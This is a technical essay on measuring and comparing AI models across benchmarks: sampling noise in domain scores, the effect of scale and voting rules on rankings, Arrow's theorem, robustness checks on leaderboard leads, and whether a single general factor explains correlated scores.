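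The researchers assembled about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate each one from 0 to 5 on 18 abilities. The two models' ratings differed so much on two abilities that the researchers dropped those abilities. Many of the other 16 usually appeared together in the same questions, so the researchers merged the 16 into eight.

Their statistical model predicts success from the difference between a system's ability and the level a question demands. When a question demands several abilities, the model combines the differences into a value between their mean and their minimum, similar to the generalised means of the previous section. Suppose a system exceeds one demand by 3 and falls short of another by 1. Leaving out a constant that applies to all questions, averaging the two differences would predict a 73% chance of success, and using only the lower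 one would predict 27%. Their rule predicts 42%. They chose it mainly because it recovered the known abilities of simulated systems well, so it is unclear whether real tasks work this way.

The six systems tested, three from Google and three from OpenAI, had similarly shaped profiles. All were relatively strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in reasoning about objects and how to use them. Scores varied less between systems than between abilities. But the size of the gap between two abilities is hard to interpret, because a demand of 4 may not be equally hard on both. A standard deviation over these eight abilities would therefore partly reflect how the experts wrote the rubrics.

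Prunty and colleagues used questionnaires from 410 employees to find out what work requires. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job, such as checking or problem solving, and for each activity divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. The researchers used these points as weights and combined them with the profiles to score how suitable each system was for each activity.

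Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. A single general score would have been enough to choose the best of these six systems. The profiles affected the order mainly among the weaker systems, where GPT-4o mini rose on activities such as building rapport. One reason the rankings were so stable is that employees weighted abilities similarly for most activities, with knowledge, planning, memory and language near the top in almost all of them. Descriptions as broad as "problem solving" cover many tasks, so this result doesn't show that rankings would be equally stable for narrow tasks.

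The points also measure importance, not difficulty. A shop assistant and an actuary might both give half their points to working with numbers, but a system that can add up a bill may be unable to price a pension. Prunty and colleagues therefore treat the results as a guide to which tasks to try first, not as probabilities of success. They would prefer to rate workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the benchmark questions, which would put the demands of work and the abilities of systems on one scale.

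### How much of the spread is chance

All these measures have a problem in common: scores differ between domains even when the model's ability doesn't. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the domain. Its score in a domain with *n* questions has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*),

which is 12.6 points with 10 questions and 4 points with 100. A tester who used 10 questions per domain would thus report a spread of about 12.6 points for a perfectly even model.

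Low scores are affected as well. With five domains of 10 questions each, the even model's lowest domain score would average about 65, and with twenty such domains it would be about 55. The lowest score tends to fall as a tester adds domains, even if the model has no weakness.

Some published differences rest on very few questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that in the college physics exam, Qwen3-4B beat the larger Qwen3-14B in special relativity (71% to 57%) and electromagnetism (83% to 67%), despite a lower overall score. The percentages imply that there were 14 questions on relativity and six on electromagnetism, so the smaller model led by two questions in relativity and one in electromagnetism. Those leads are too small to be a reason to prefer it for either subject.

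Testers can correct for this by subtracting the variance that chance would produce. The steps are as follows.

1. Calculate the variance of the domain scores, dividing by the number of domains minus one because the mean comes from the same scores.
2. For each domain, estimate the sampling variance as *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*, where *p* is the share of correct answers, and average these values over the domains.
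3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The square root of what remains is an estimate of the true spread.

A model that scores 88, 84, 80, 76 and 72 in five domains has a mean score of 80. The squared differences from the mean add up to 160, so the variance is 160 / 4 = 40 and the apparent spread is its square root, 6.3 points. The estimate of the true spread depends on how many questions the scores are based on.

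| Questions per domain | Observed variance | Variance expected from chance | Remainder | Estimated true spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 63 | −23 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 4.9 points |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 6.0 points |

With 25 questions per domain, the scores vary less than we would expect from chance alone, so they give no evidence that the model is uneven. With 100 questions per domain, the evidence is still modest, because an even model would show a variance of 40 or more about 4% of the time. An estimate of spread from only five domains is also imprecise.

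Noise matters much less when a model fails severely in one domain. With 10 questions per domain, chance adds about 70 to Model A's expected variance, but its true variance (also dividing by four) is 1,125. Even a very short test would reveal its weakness in image reading. Noise is therefore mainly an objection to claims that one model is slightly more jagged than another.

The correction covers only random variation from sampling questions and answers. Running the same 15 contest questions many times gives a more precise score on those questions, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a different 15. The correction also doesn't remove errors in the human baseline, which affect the jaggedness index directly.

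Another way to check whether differences are real is to see if they recur across models. For each benchmark in their study, Uppadhyay and colleagues ranked the languages by each of seven models' scores and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of about 0.75, and was greater than chance would explain on every benchmark, so the same languages tended to be hard for all the models. But where each language has its own questions, an unusually hard set would lower every model's score and look like a real difference. The check also can't confirm a weakness that only one model has, such as Model A's.

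One question of each type in the long tail can't distinguish a model that succeeds 80% of the time on every type from one that always succeeds on 80% of types and always fails on the rest. Two different questions of each type can, because the first model would get one right and one wrong on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of types, and the second never would.

If *s* is the share of types with one right and one wrong answer, and *p* is the overall success rate, the variance of the true success rates is *p*(1 − *p*) − *s*/2. If 16% of the pairs were split and *p*(1 − *p*) were 0.16, the variance would be 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, which is a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points. With two questions for each of 300 rare types, the test would need only 600 questions. It would show how uneven the model was across rare tasks, but not which ones it fails.

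## The view that no way of combining tasks is neutral

A measure of spread shows how unevenly a model performs, but someone choosing between two models still has to decide which is better overall. To do that, they need a scale for the scores, a weight for each domain and a rule for combining the weighted scores. On this view, the scores don't determine any of these choices, and different reasonable choices can put different models first.

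### Benchmark points have no fixed size

Models A and B tie at 80 on the mean of their percentages. Two other scales break the tie in opposite directions.

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of percentages | 80 | 80 | Tie |
| Mean of logarithms, converted back to a percentage | 69.6 | 80 | B |
| Mean of log-odds | 2.08 | 1.39 | A |

The log-odds of a score *s* are ln(*s* / (100 − *s*)), the same conversion that BenchPress uses. A score of 95 becomes 2.944 and a score of 20 becomes −1.386, so Model A's mean is (4 × 2.944 − 1.386) / 5 = 2.08. All three scales put the models in the same order within each domain, but they give different weight to the gaps between scores. The logarithmic scale compares scores by ratio, as the geometric mean does, so Model A's low score in image reading greatly reduces its mean. Log-odds stretch both ends of the range, so a rise from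 95 to 99 counts about as much as one from 50 to 84, which favours Model A because it has four scores of 95.

People who write tests make a similar choice, often without noticing. Suppose questions come in ten levels of difficulty, and a model answers everything up to its own level. One designer writes ten questions at each level. Another writes 55 at level six and five at each of the other nine. A model that rises from level five to level six gains 10 points on the first test and 55 on the second. Rising again to level seven adds 10 points on the first and 5 on the second. Both tests would rank any set of models in the same order, but this model's progress would look steady on the first test and like a large gain followed by a small one on the second.

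The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that an extra benchmark point, unlike an extra degree Celsius, doesn't always represent the same increase. If you answer four of ten maths questions and a friend answers six, your friend is probably better at maths, but not 50% better. More elaborate measures have the same problem. For example, the Epoch index gets its intervals from an assumed logistic curve, although other curves can fit the data as well.

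METR's time horizon has a natural unit, but the essay questions whether ability grows in proportion to it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had 719. Measured in minutes, that increase is larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5. The measurements are compatible with both ways of counting.

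Averaging across domains also requires a common unit, so the mean treats a point in mathematics as equal to a point in image reading. With different photographs, Model A might have trailed in image reading by 30 points instead of 60, and it would have led by 6 points overall.

The percentage is the right scale if every correct answer is worth the same to a user, because the mean then gives the expected number of useful answers, which is all the user needs. The essay makes a similar exception for chess, where being good at the game is almost the same as winning. Problems arise when people read a score as a measure of something broader, such as mathematical ability.

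### The choice of a reference machine

Engineers who test computers faced a version of this problem decades ago. They often divide a computer's running time on each program by a reference machine's time, then average the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned in *How not to lie with statistics* that using the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions.

| | Computer X | Computer Y | X relative to Y | Y relative to X |
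|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 10 s | 20 s | 0.5 | 2 |
| Program 2 | 40 s | 20 s | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **25 s** | **20 s** | **1.25** | **1.25** |
| **Geometric mean** | **20 s** | **20 s** | **1** | **1** |

Whichever of X and Y is the reference, the other machine seems to take 25% longer. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking regardless of the reference machine. The textbook extract *Choosing the Right Mean* explains that the reference machine's times cancel out because the ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios.

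The same thing happens when testers divide a model's scores by human scores. Suppose people score 50 in the first four domains and 90 in reading images. Model A then leads, with an average ratio of 1.56 to Model B's 1.46. If people instead score 90 in the first four and 50 in reading images, Model B leads by 1.03 to 0.92. With the geometric mean of the ratios, Model B leads by 15% whichever human scores are used.

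But a consistent answer can still be the wrong one for a given purpose. Computer Y finishes both programs in a total of 40 seconds and X takes 50, yet their geometric means are equal. For AI models, the result can also depend on whether we count right answers or wrong ones. Model A's error rates are 5% in four domains and 80% in the fifth. Its geometric mean of errors is 8.7%, which is better than Model B's 20%, but Model B has the better geometric mean of scores. The two models have the same arithmetic mean whether we use scores or errors.

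### Domains as voters

We can avoid the question of units by only ranking the models in each domain. If each domain counts as one vote, Model A beats Model B by four to one. The size of each lead doesn't affect the result, so Model A would still win by four to one if it scored 81 instead of 95 in the four domains it wins, even though its mean would fall to 68.8.

With three or more models, voting can fail to produce a ranking. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) give an example with nine tasks. Their first three models are labelled D, E and F here, and a model added later is labelled G.

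| Number of tasks | Order of the three models | Order after G joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | D, E, F | D, E, G, F |
| 3 | E, F, D | E, G, F, D |
| 2 | F, D, E | F, D, E, G |

Model D beats model E on six of nine tasks, E beats model F on seven, and F beats D on five. Majority voting therefore ranks D above E, E above F, and F above D, so it produces no best model.

Some benchmarks, including HELM, use the mean win rate instead, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Before G joins, D and E tie for first with 10 wins each, and F has 7. After G joins, E leads with 19 wins to D's 16, although the order of D, E and F is the same on every task as before. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for D, but their rankings give 16. E leads either way.) G loses to E on every task, so E's developer could have broken the tie by submitting a slightly weaker version of E.

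*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in HELM's results for MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Here the voters are three metrics, namely accuracy, running time and length of output. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. The paper reports reversals like this in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

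### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some problem of this kind is unavoidable. In Zhang and Hardt's version, the benchmark has at least three models and three tasks, and its rule uses only the order of the models on each task. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

1. It produces a ranking for every possible combination of orders.
2. If one model beats another on every task, it ranks above the other overall.
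3. The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, so a third model can't change it.
4. No single task determines the overall order regardless of the rest.

Majority voting violates the first condition, because it sometimes produces a cycle. The mean win rate violates the third. Ranking models by their mathematics scores alone would satisfy the first three but violate the fourth.

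The theorem shows that every rule based on order fails for some combination of results, but not how often or how badly such rules fail on real benchmarks.

### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how easily real rankings change. Their diversity score is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 when the tasks' rankings are unrelated. To test stability on benchmarks that average scores, they imagined replacing some of a task's answer labels with random ones. This pulls every model's score towards chance without changing the expected order on that task. They then used a program to search for the pattern of noise that changed the overall ranking most.

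Randomising some of a task's labels has the same effect as giving the task less weight. If half the labels in image reading were random, the 60-point gap between Models A and B would shrink to 30, just as it would if the test counted that domain half as much. The program could randomise 99% or more of a task's labels, which would almost remove the task.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that change order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the possible distance |
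|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (8 language tasks) | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE (9 language tasks) | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM (6 mixed tasks) | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96. This is partly a matter of logic, because weights can change the overall order only if tasks rank the models differently. The result is awkward for designers, because the benchmarks that cover the widest range of abilities tend to have the rankings that depend most on their weights.

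These are worst cases, and OpenLLM is an extreme one because Zhang and Hardt used its top 100 models, and models with similar scores change places easily. Still, when they required every task to keep at least half its labels, 13% of the pairs of OpenLLM models changed order and one model moved about 45 places.

For benchmarks that use win rates, researchers took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose inclusion would change the order of that top group. On more than half of the 11 benchmarks, at least one leading model moved at least half as far as it could within the group. On seven of the 11, however, this could mean a move of only two places, because those benchmarks compare just 26 models and the top fifth is about five.

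### How leaders change with the voting rule

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied eight voting rules to existing leaderboards that include a human baseline. On SuperGLUE, with 22 entries, the choice of rule determined whether the best system or people came first.

| Rule | What it counts | First on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Average score | ERNIE, a language model |
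| Borda | Points for each place, falling by one per place | ERNIE |
| Plurality | Number of first places | People |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | People |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten by a majority of tasks, minus rivals lost to | People |
| Minimax | The worst defeat, which should be as small as possible | A tie between ERNIE and people |
| Condorcet | Whether an entry beats every rival by a majority of tasks | Nobody |

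The systems are old, but people still claim that models have overtaken humans on benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, whether they had done so depended on the rule for combining task scores. On GLUE, the mean placed humans well behind the best systems, but other rules raised the human baseline by up to 13 places.

The rules also differed in how much the order of two systems depended on which other systems were included. Rofin and colleagues started with two random GLUE systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the first two changed. It changed about eight times under Borda and nine under Dowdall, but only about three times under Copeland and never under the arithmetic mean.

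They suggest choosing a rule by purpose, and don't claim that any single rule is correct. Plurality suits someone who cares only about first places. Someone who wants to avoid bad surprises could use the threshold rule, another of the eight, which favours the system that comes last on the fewest tasks.

### When consistent rankings exist

Arrow's first condition requires a ranking for every possible combination of orders, but real results may never include the combinations that produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues look for patterns that rule cycles out. One is the single-peaked pattern, in which we can place the models along a line so that each metric ranks one model first and, on each side of that model, ranks the others lower the further away they are.

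Their example compares three models on questions about human ageing. The newer version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, followed by the older version and then GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is the fastest, followed by the older GPT-4 and then the newer one. On length of output, the older GPT-4 ranks first, GPT-3.5 second and the newer GPT-4 third. A different model ranks first on each metric, but the models can be placed on a line, with the older GPT-4 between the newer one and GPT-3.5, so that every metric's ranking falls as you move away from its top model. The older GPT-4 beats each of the others on two metrics out of three, and GPT-3.5 beats the newer GPT-4 by the same margin, so the pairwise comparisons do not form a cycle.

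Two other patterns also guarantee a consistent majority ranking. In one, every set of models splits into two groups that no metric mixes, although metrics may disagree about which group is better. In the other, any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. (The first two patterns require an odd number of metrics.)

The researchers tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on all 57 MMLU subjects, which gave 198,702 cases. Majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 93.7% of them, compared with 66.6% for random orders. When they used three metrics, the result depended heavily on which ones they chose.

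| Metrics used | Cases with a consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

The first two rows are less impressive than they look. The accuracy measures differ mainly in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow in an answer, so they rank models in nearly the same way. Most of the model sets also contained only three to five models, and the patterns became less common as the sets grew. On OpenML, a separate collection of 80 datasets, only four fitted any of the patterns and 40 had a consistent ranking.

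Even then, there was often a partial answer. On another 21 OpenML datasets, one model beat all the others, although there were cycles among the rest. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues recommend the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. In 18 of those 19 cases, the group was smaller than the full list. Users can then choose from this shortlist by whatever matters most to them.

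This addresses the worry about cycles better than it does the wider objection. The vote between Models A and B is consistent, but a lead of 60 points still counts as one vote. The voters in the study were metrics, so it doesn't show how often domains such as law and image reading would produce a consistent ranking.

### Scores that can be compared

A more direct reply is that Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that discard everything except order, and benchmarks don't have to do that. If a point is worth the same in every domain, the size of a gap is useful information, and the arithmetic mean uses it. The mean therefore doesn't fully meet the third condition, because the overall order of two models can change when the gaps change, even if every task still ranks the two the same way. But a third model's scores don't enter the comparison, so they can't affect that order. This is why adding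 systems never reversed a pair under the mean in the tests by Rofin and colleagues.

The mean keeps this advantage only if the scale doesn't depend on the other models. Testers sometimes divide each score by the best model's score, or express it in standard deviations from the average model. Adding a new model can then change the scale in one domain and reverse the order of two older models.

The reply also depends on scores being comparable, which requires a common unit. Users can sometimes supply one, such as minutes of work saved. Suppose a correct answer saves ten minutes in image reading and two minutes in each of the other four tasks, and a wrong answer wastes no time. Model A then saves an average of (4 × 0.95 × 2 + 0.20 × 10) / 5 = 1.92 minutes per task, and Model B saves (4 × 0.80 × 2 + 0.80 × 10) / 5 = 2.88. Model B is better for that user, but another user with different savings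 could reasonably prefer Model A.

### Checks on a claimed lead

Testers who keep the mean can still check whether a lead depends on a few tasks. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) proposes three checks that use only published results. Suppose Model A's image-reading score rises from 20 to 25, giving it a mean of 81 and a one-point lead over Model B.

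- The effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads across tasks. Here it is 1 / 31.3 = 0.03, and Oh counts anything up to 0.2 as a failure.
- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the leader scores higher. Here it is 80%, and the pass mark is anything above 60%.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would end the lead. Without mathematics, Model A's mean falls to 77.5 and Model B leads. One task in five is 20%, which fails, because Oh requires more than 20%.

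Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models on most of the leaderboards in the study. The table gives the percentage of pairs that failed each check on seven of the ten leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
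| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena (two-way classification) | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Across all ten leaderboards, just over half of the pairs failed at least one check. The two forecasting rows use the same models and datasets, but one squares the errors, which gives large mistakes more influence. This change of scale alone raised the failure rate from 62% to 75%.

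On HELM MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where people most want to know who leads. Using all 57 subjects instead of seven made little difference, which makes sense because more tasks reduce chance error but don't make a lead more even across tasks. A lead that fails the check can therefore be real and repeatable on average, even if it comes entirely from a minority of tasks.

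The checks also involve choices. The win rate ignores the size of each lead, and the breakdown point depends on how testers divide the benchmark into tasks. Oh doesn't treat the thresholds as uniquely correct and accepts that the mean helps people find good models, but objects to calling a model "state of the art" when the only evidence is a higher average.

### When the choice of rule matters

The choice of rule often doesn't change which model ranks first. Model B scores 80 in every domain and Model C scores 60, so any sensible rule puts B first. Different rules can also agree when each model is better in one domain. Suppose one model scores 90 and 70 in two domains and another scores 65 and 85. Sorted from lowest to highest, the first model's scores are 70 and 90 and the second's are 65 and 85, so the first is higher at each position. With equal weights, it will have the higher average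 on percentages, logarithms, log-odds or any other scale that rises with the score, provided both domains use the same scale.

When each model's scores are sorted from lowest to highest, Model A's lowest score is 20 and Model C's is 60, but A's score is higher at every later position. Most rules rank A above C, including the mean, the geometric mean and the vote. The harmonic mean ranks C above A, by 60 to 54.3. Choosing A is therefore safe unless the user has a reason to penalise low scores as heavily as the harmonic mean does.

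GPT-5 and the planning program LAMA perform so similarly that the winner depends on the rule for combining tasks. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks in total and LAMA solved 204, but LAMA did better in five domains, worse in two and tied in one. LAMA also has the higher geometric mean, 51% to 50%. Log-odds can't separate them, because each planner has a perfect score in one domain and the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

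Users can also ask which weights would make a given model win. Rofin and colleagues did this for SuperGLUE using weighted majority votes. T5 would beat every rival if BoolQ and MultiRC each had half the weight and the other tasks had none. Ten of the 22 entries could win with some set of weights. The other 12, including RoBERTa, could not, so someone who accepted majority voting could rule them out without deciding how much each task should count.

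## Whether one ability explains why scores rise together

The choice of weights matters less when the models that lead in one domain also lead in the others. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, but whether they predict performance in untested domains depends on the cause. If a single ability drives performance on every task, a model with a high general score should also do well on untested tasks. If developers instead improve many separate skills at the same time, scores rise together only for the skills they have worked on, and a general score gives no information about the others.

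### What principal component analysis measures

Researchers often study this with principal component analysis, which summarises a table of scores with a few weighted sums. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of *r*, and we rescale each to a variance of 1. The first component is then based on the sum of the two scores and has a variance of 1 + *r*. The second is based on their difference and has a variance of 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.8, the first component holds 1.8 / 2 = 90% of the variance. If the benchmarks are unrelated, each component holds half. For *k* benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is

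(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*,

which is 82% for ten benchmarks with correlations of 0.8.

Even random data has a largest component, so researchers run the same analysis on random data of the same shape and disregard any component that is no larger than chance would produce.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham applied this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had results at several reasoning settings, he used the best. He filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. This assumes that models with similar known scores would also have similar missing ones, so it may make the first component look stronger than it is.

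The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 among the 12 benchmarks that made up most of the total. A model therefore gets a high value by doing well on everything, and Burnham calls this component "General Capability".

The second component was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. The second gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights to some tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham calls it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The newest of these ten models are from 2025, and later models may not follow the pattern.

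Other researchers have found a larger general component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79% for 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 12 benchmarks. These figures may be higher than Burnham's partly because his benchmarks cover more kinds of task, including video and games. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because requiring a score on it would have removed at least 30 of the 96 combinations. Such studies can easily omit a domain in which models are uneven because they lack data on it.

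### The "deep" and "contingent" readings

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work, and the scores still rise together.

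AI has sometimes resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo was better than any human at go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text, then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark data look much the same in both worlds because most benchmarks test skills that developers want to improve. The scores show that these skills improved together, but not whether work on one improved the others. To tell the two worlds apart, we would need to test skills that nobody had worked on. A profile like Model A's, strong everywhere except in reading images, would be very surprising in the deep world, but we would expect it in the contingent world if the developer had neglected images. The difference matters even more for the long tail, since a developer might fund separate work on fifty domains but could hardly do so for thousands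 of rare types of task.

Burnham counts the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though they might spend heavily even if skills carried over well between tasks. The comparison by Ho and colleagues is weak evidence against the contingent world, because benchmarks that developers advertise and those they don't gave similar estimates of capability. But developers may also train skills for which they advertise no benchmark.

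Burnham proposes a more direct test. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure its questions had not leaked into training data, and check whether its scores correlate with general capability. A high correlation would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. He also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a test based on well-known examples such as clock reading would make models look more uneven than they are.

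### How release dates can create a general factor

Newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything. This alone can make unrelated skills look like a single ability.

Suppose developers improve two skills each year through entirely separate work. A model's score in each skill is the sum of a part that depends on its release date and a part that has nothing to do with the date or with the other skill. If the date part has a standard deviation of 2 and the other part has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of each score is 2² + 1² = 5. The two scores have only the date part in common, so their covariance is 2² = 4 and their correlation is

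4 / 5 = 0.8.

The same calculation works for other ratios. The last column gives the first component's share of the variance for ten such skills.

| Spread due to date, compared with all other spread | Correlation between any two skills | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% |
| Half as large | 0.2 | 28% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 55% |
| Twice as large | 0.8 | 82% |
| Three times as large | 0.9 | 91% |

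When the two kinds of spread are equal, the first component accounts for about as much of the variance as it does in Burnham's data, even though the ten skills share nothing except that they improve over time.

Among models with the same release date, the date part would not vary, so these skills would be uncorrelated. Any correlation that remained in real data would need another explanation. That could be a common ability, or it could be money, since a developer with more computing power and better data may be ahead in every skill. Comparing models of the same date can therefore rule out release date as the whole explanation, but it can't rule out the contingent world.

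If there is a single ability and it has grown over the years, removing the effect of release date also removes some of the real difference in that ability between old and new models. Zhu makes this point, and treats the adjustment as a way to find out what benchmarks measure beyond release date.

### What remains after removing the trend

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, contest mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores. In tests of human abilities, it usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

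He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. In contest mathematics the line rose by 34 points a year, so a model had to score 34 points higher than one released a year earlier to keep the same position relative to the trend.

After Krakauer subtracted these trends, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with a mean of 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Random data of this size would rarely give a share above 41%, so the rise over time doesn't fully explain the correlations. But a straight line may not remove the whole trend. Krakauer says progress sped up around mid-2024, so models released after that could all be above the line on every benchmark.

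This result supports using one general score, at least for text-based tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. Krakauer's core benchmarks include no images or agent tasks, where Burnham found signs of a second dimension.

Zhu's data, from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, are more recent and include benchmarks of professional and agentic work. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share by 14.9 points, to about 60%. The four benchmarks of professional and agentic work did not form a separate factor, and they correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Zhu's results are better evidence for a general score than Krakauer's because the tasks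 are more varied.

Zhu also predicted each of those four benchmarks from the other eleven. With the linear methods that predicted best, using three factors instead of one reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. For these benchmarks, a profile therefore seems to contain some information that a single score leaves out, but not much. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that a second dimension improved their predictions of missing scores.

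### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest around 2023 and has weakened since. He divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using the four core benchmarks other than graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
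| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

With all five benchmarks, he found 92% in the second period and 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He attributes this to developers first taking the same approach, using larger models and more data, and then starting to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

If Krakauer is right, a general score has become less informative and a profile more useful. But the evidence for a decline is weak. Scores from four models can yield at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. Krakauer treats the last figure as descriptive, and his tests against random data did not confirm a second factor in any period where he could run them.

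He also argues that the fall from 92% to 77% can't be an effect of date, because there is almost no trend within six months. But the 92% figure comes from a 13-month period, which is long enough for the trend to strengthen the correlations. Saturation could also have caused the fall, because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, leaving less room for models to differ in general strength. In the invented example, halving the spread that skills have in common, from twice the other spread to the same size, lowers their correlation from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the skills haven't become any more specialised.

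Krakauer also bases his case for specialisation on what was left after he removed the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, with a mean of −0.24, and he concludes that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on another, so the remaining correlations must average about −1/4 even if no skill interferes with any other.

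The correlations for individual pairs are more informative than their average. Contest mathematics and graduate-level science still had a correlation of 0.59, and school mathematics and coding had one of 0.53, but the correlation between school mathematics and graduate-level science was −0.80. This suggests two groups of related skills in addition to the general factor. They might be worth separate columns in a profile, although 19 models are too few to be confident about them.

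### Separating ability from model size

Model size, like release date, can make scores rise together, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate size from ability using 4,395 open models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language tasks. He measured size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

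The groups had an average rank correlation of 0.64. Model size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the group. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Much of the correlation between tasks therefore exists even among models of similar size, which supports the view that a general score is informative. However, some pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated, and his comparison with random data suggested six separate factors. Both findings support publishing a profile.

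Kearns goes further and concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. He compared several statistical models, some with size as an influence on ability. He also rescaled some of the scores to account for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between size and performance. He reports how much of the shared variance each of the largest factors accounted for.

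| Scores | Size included | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Original percentages | No | 72%, 16% |
| Rescaled | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Rescaled | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

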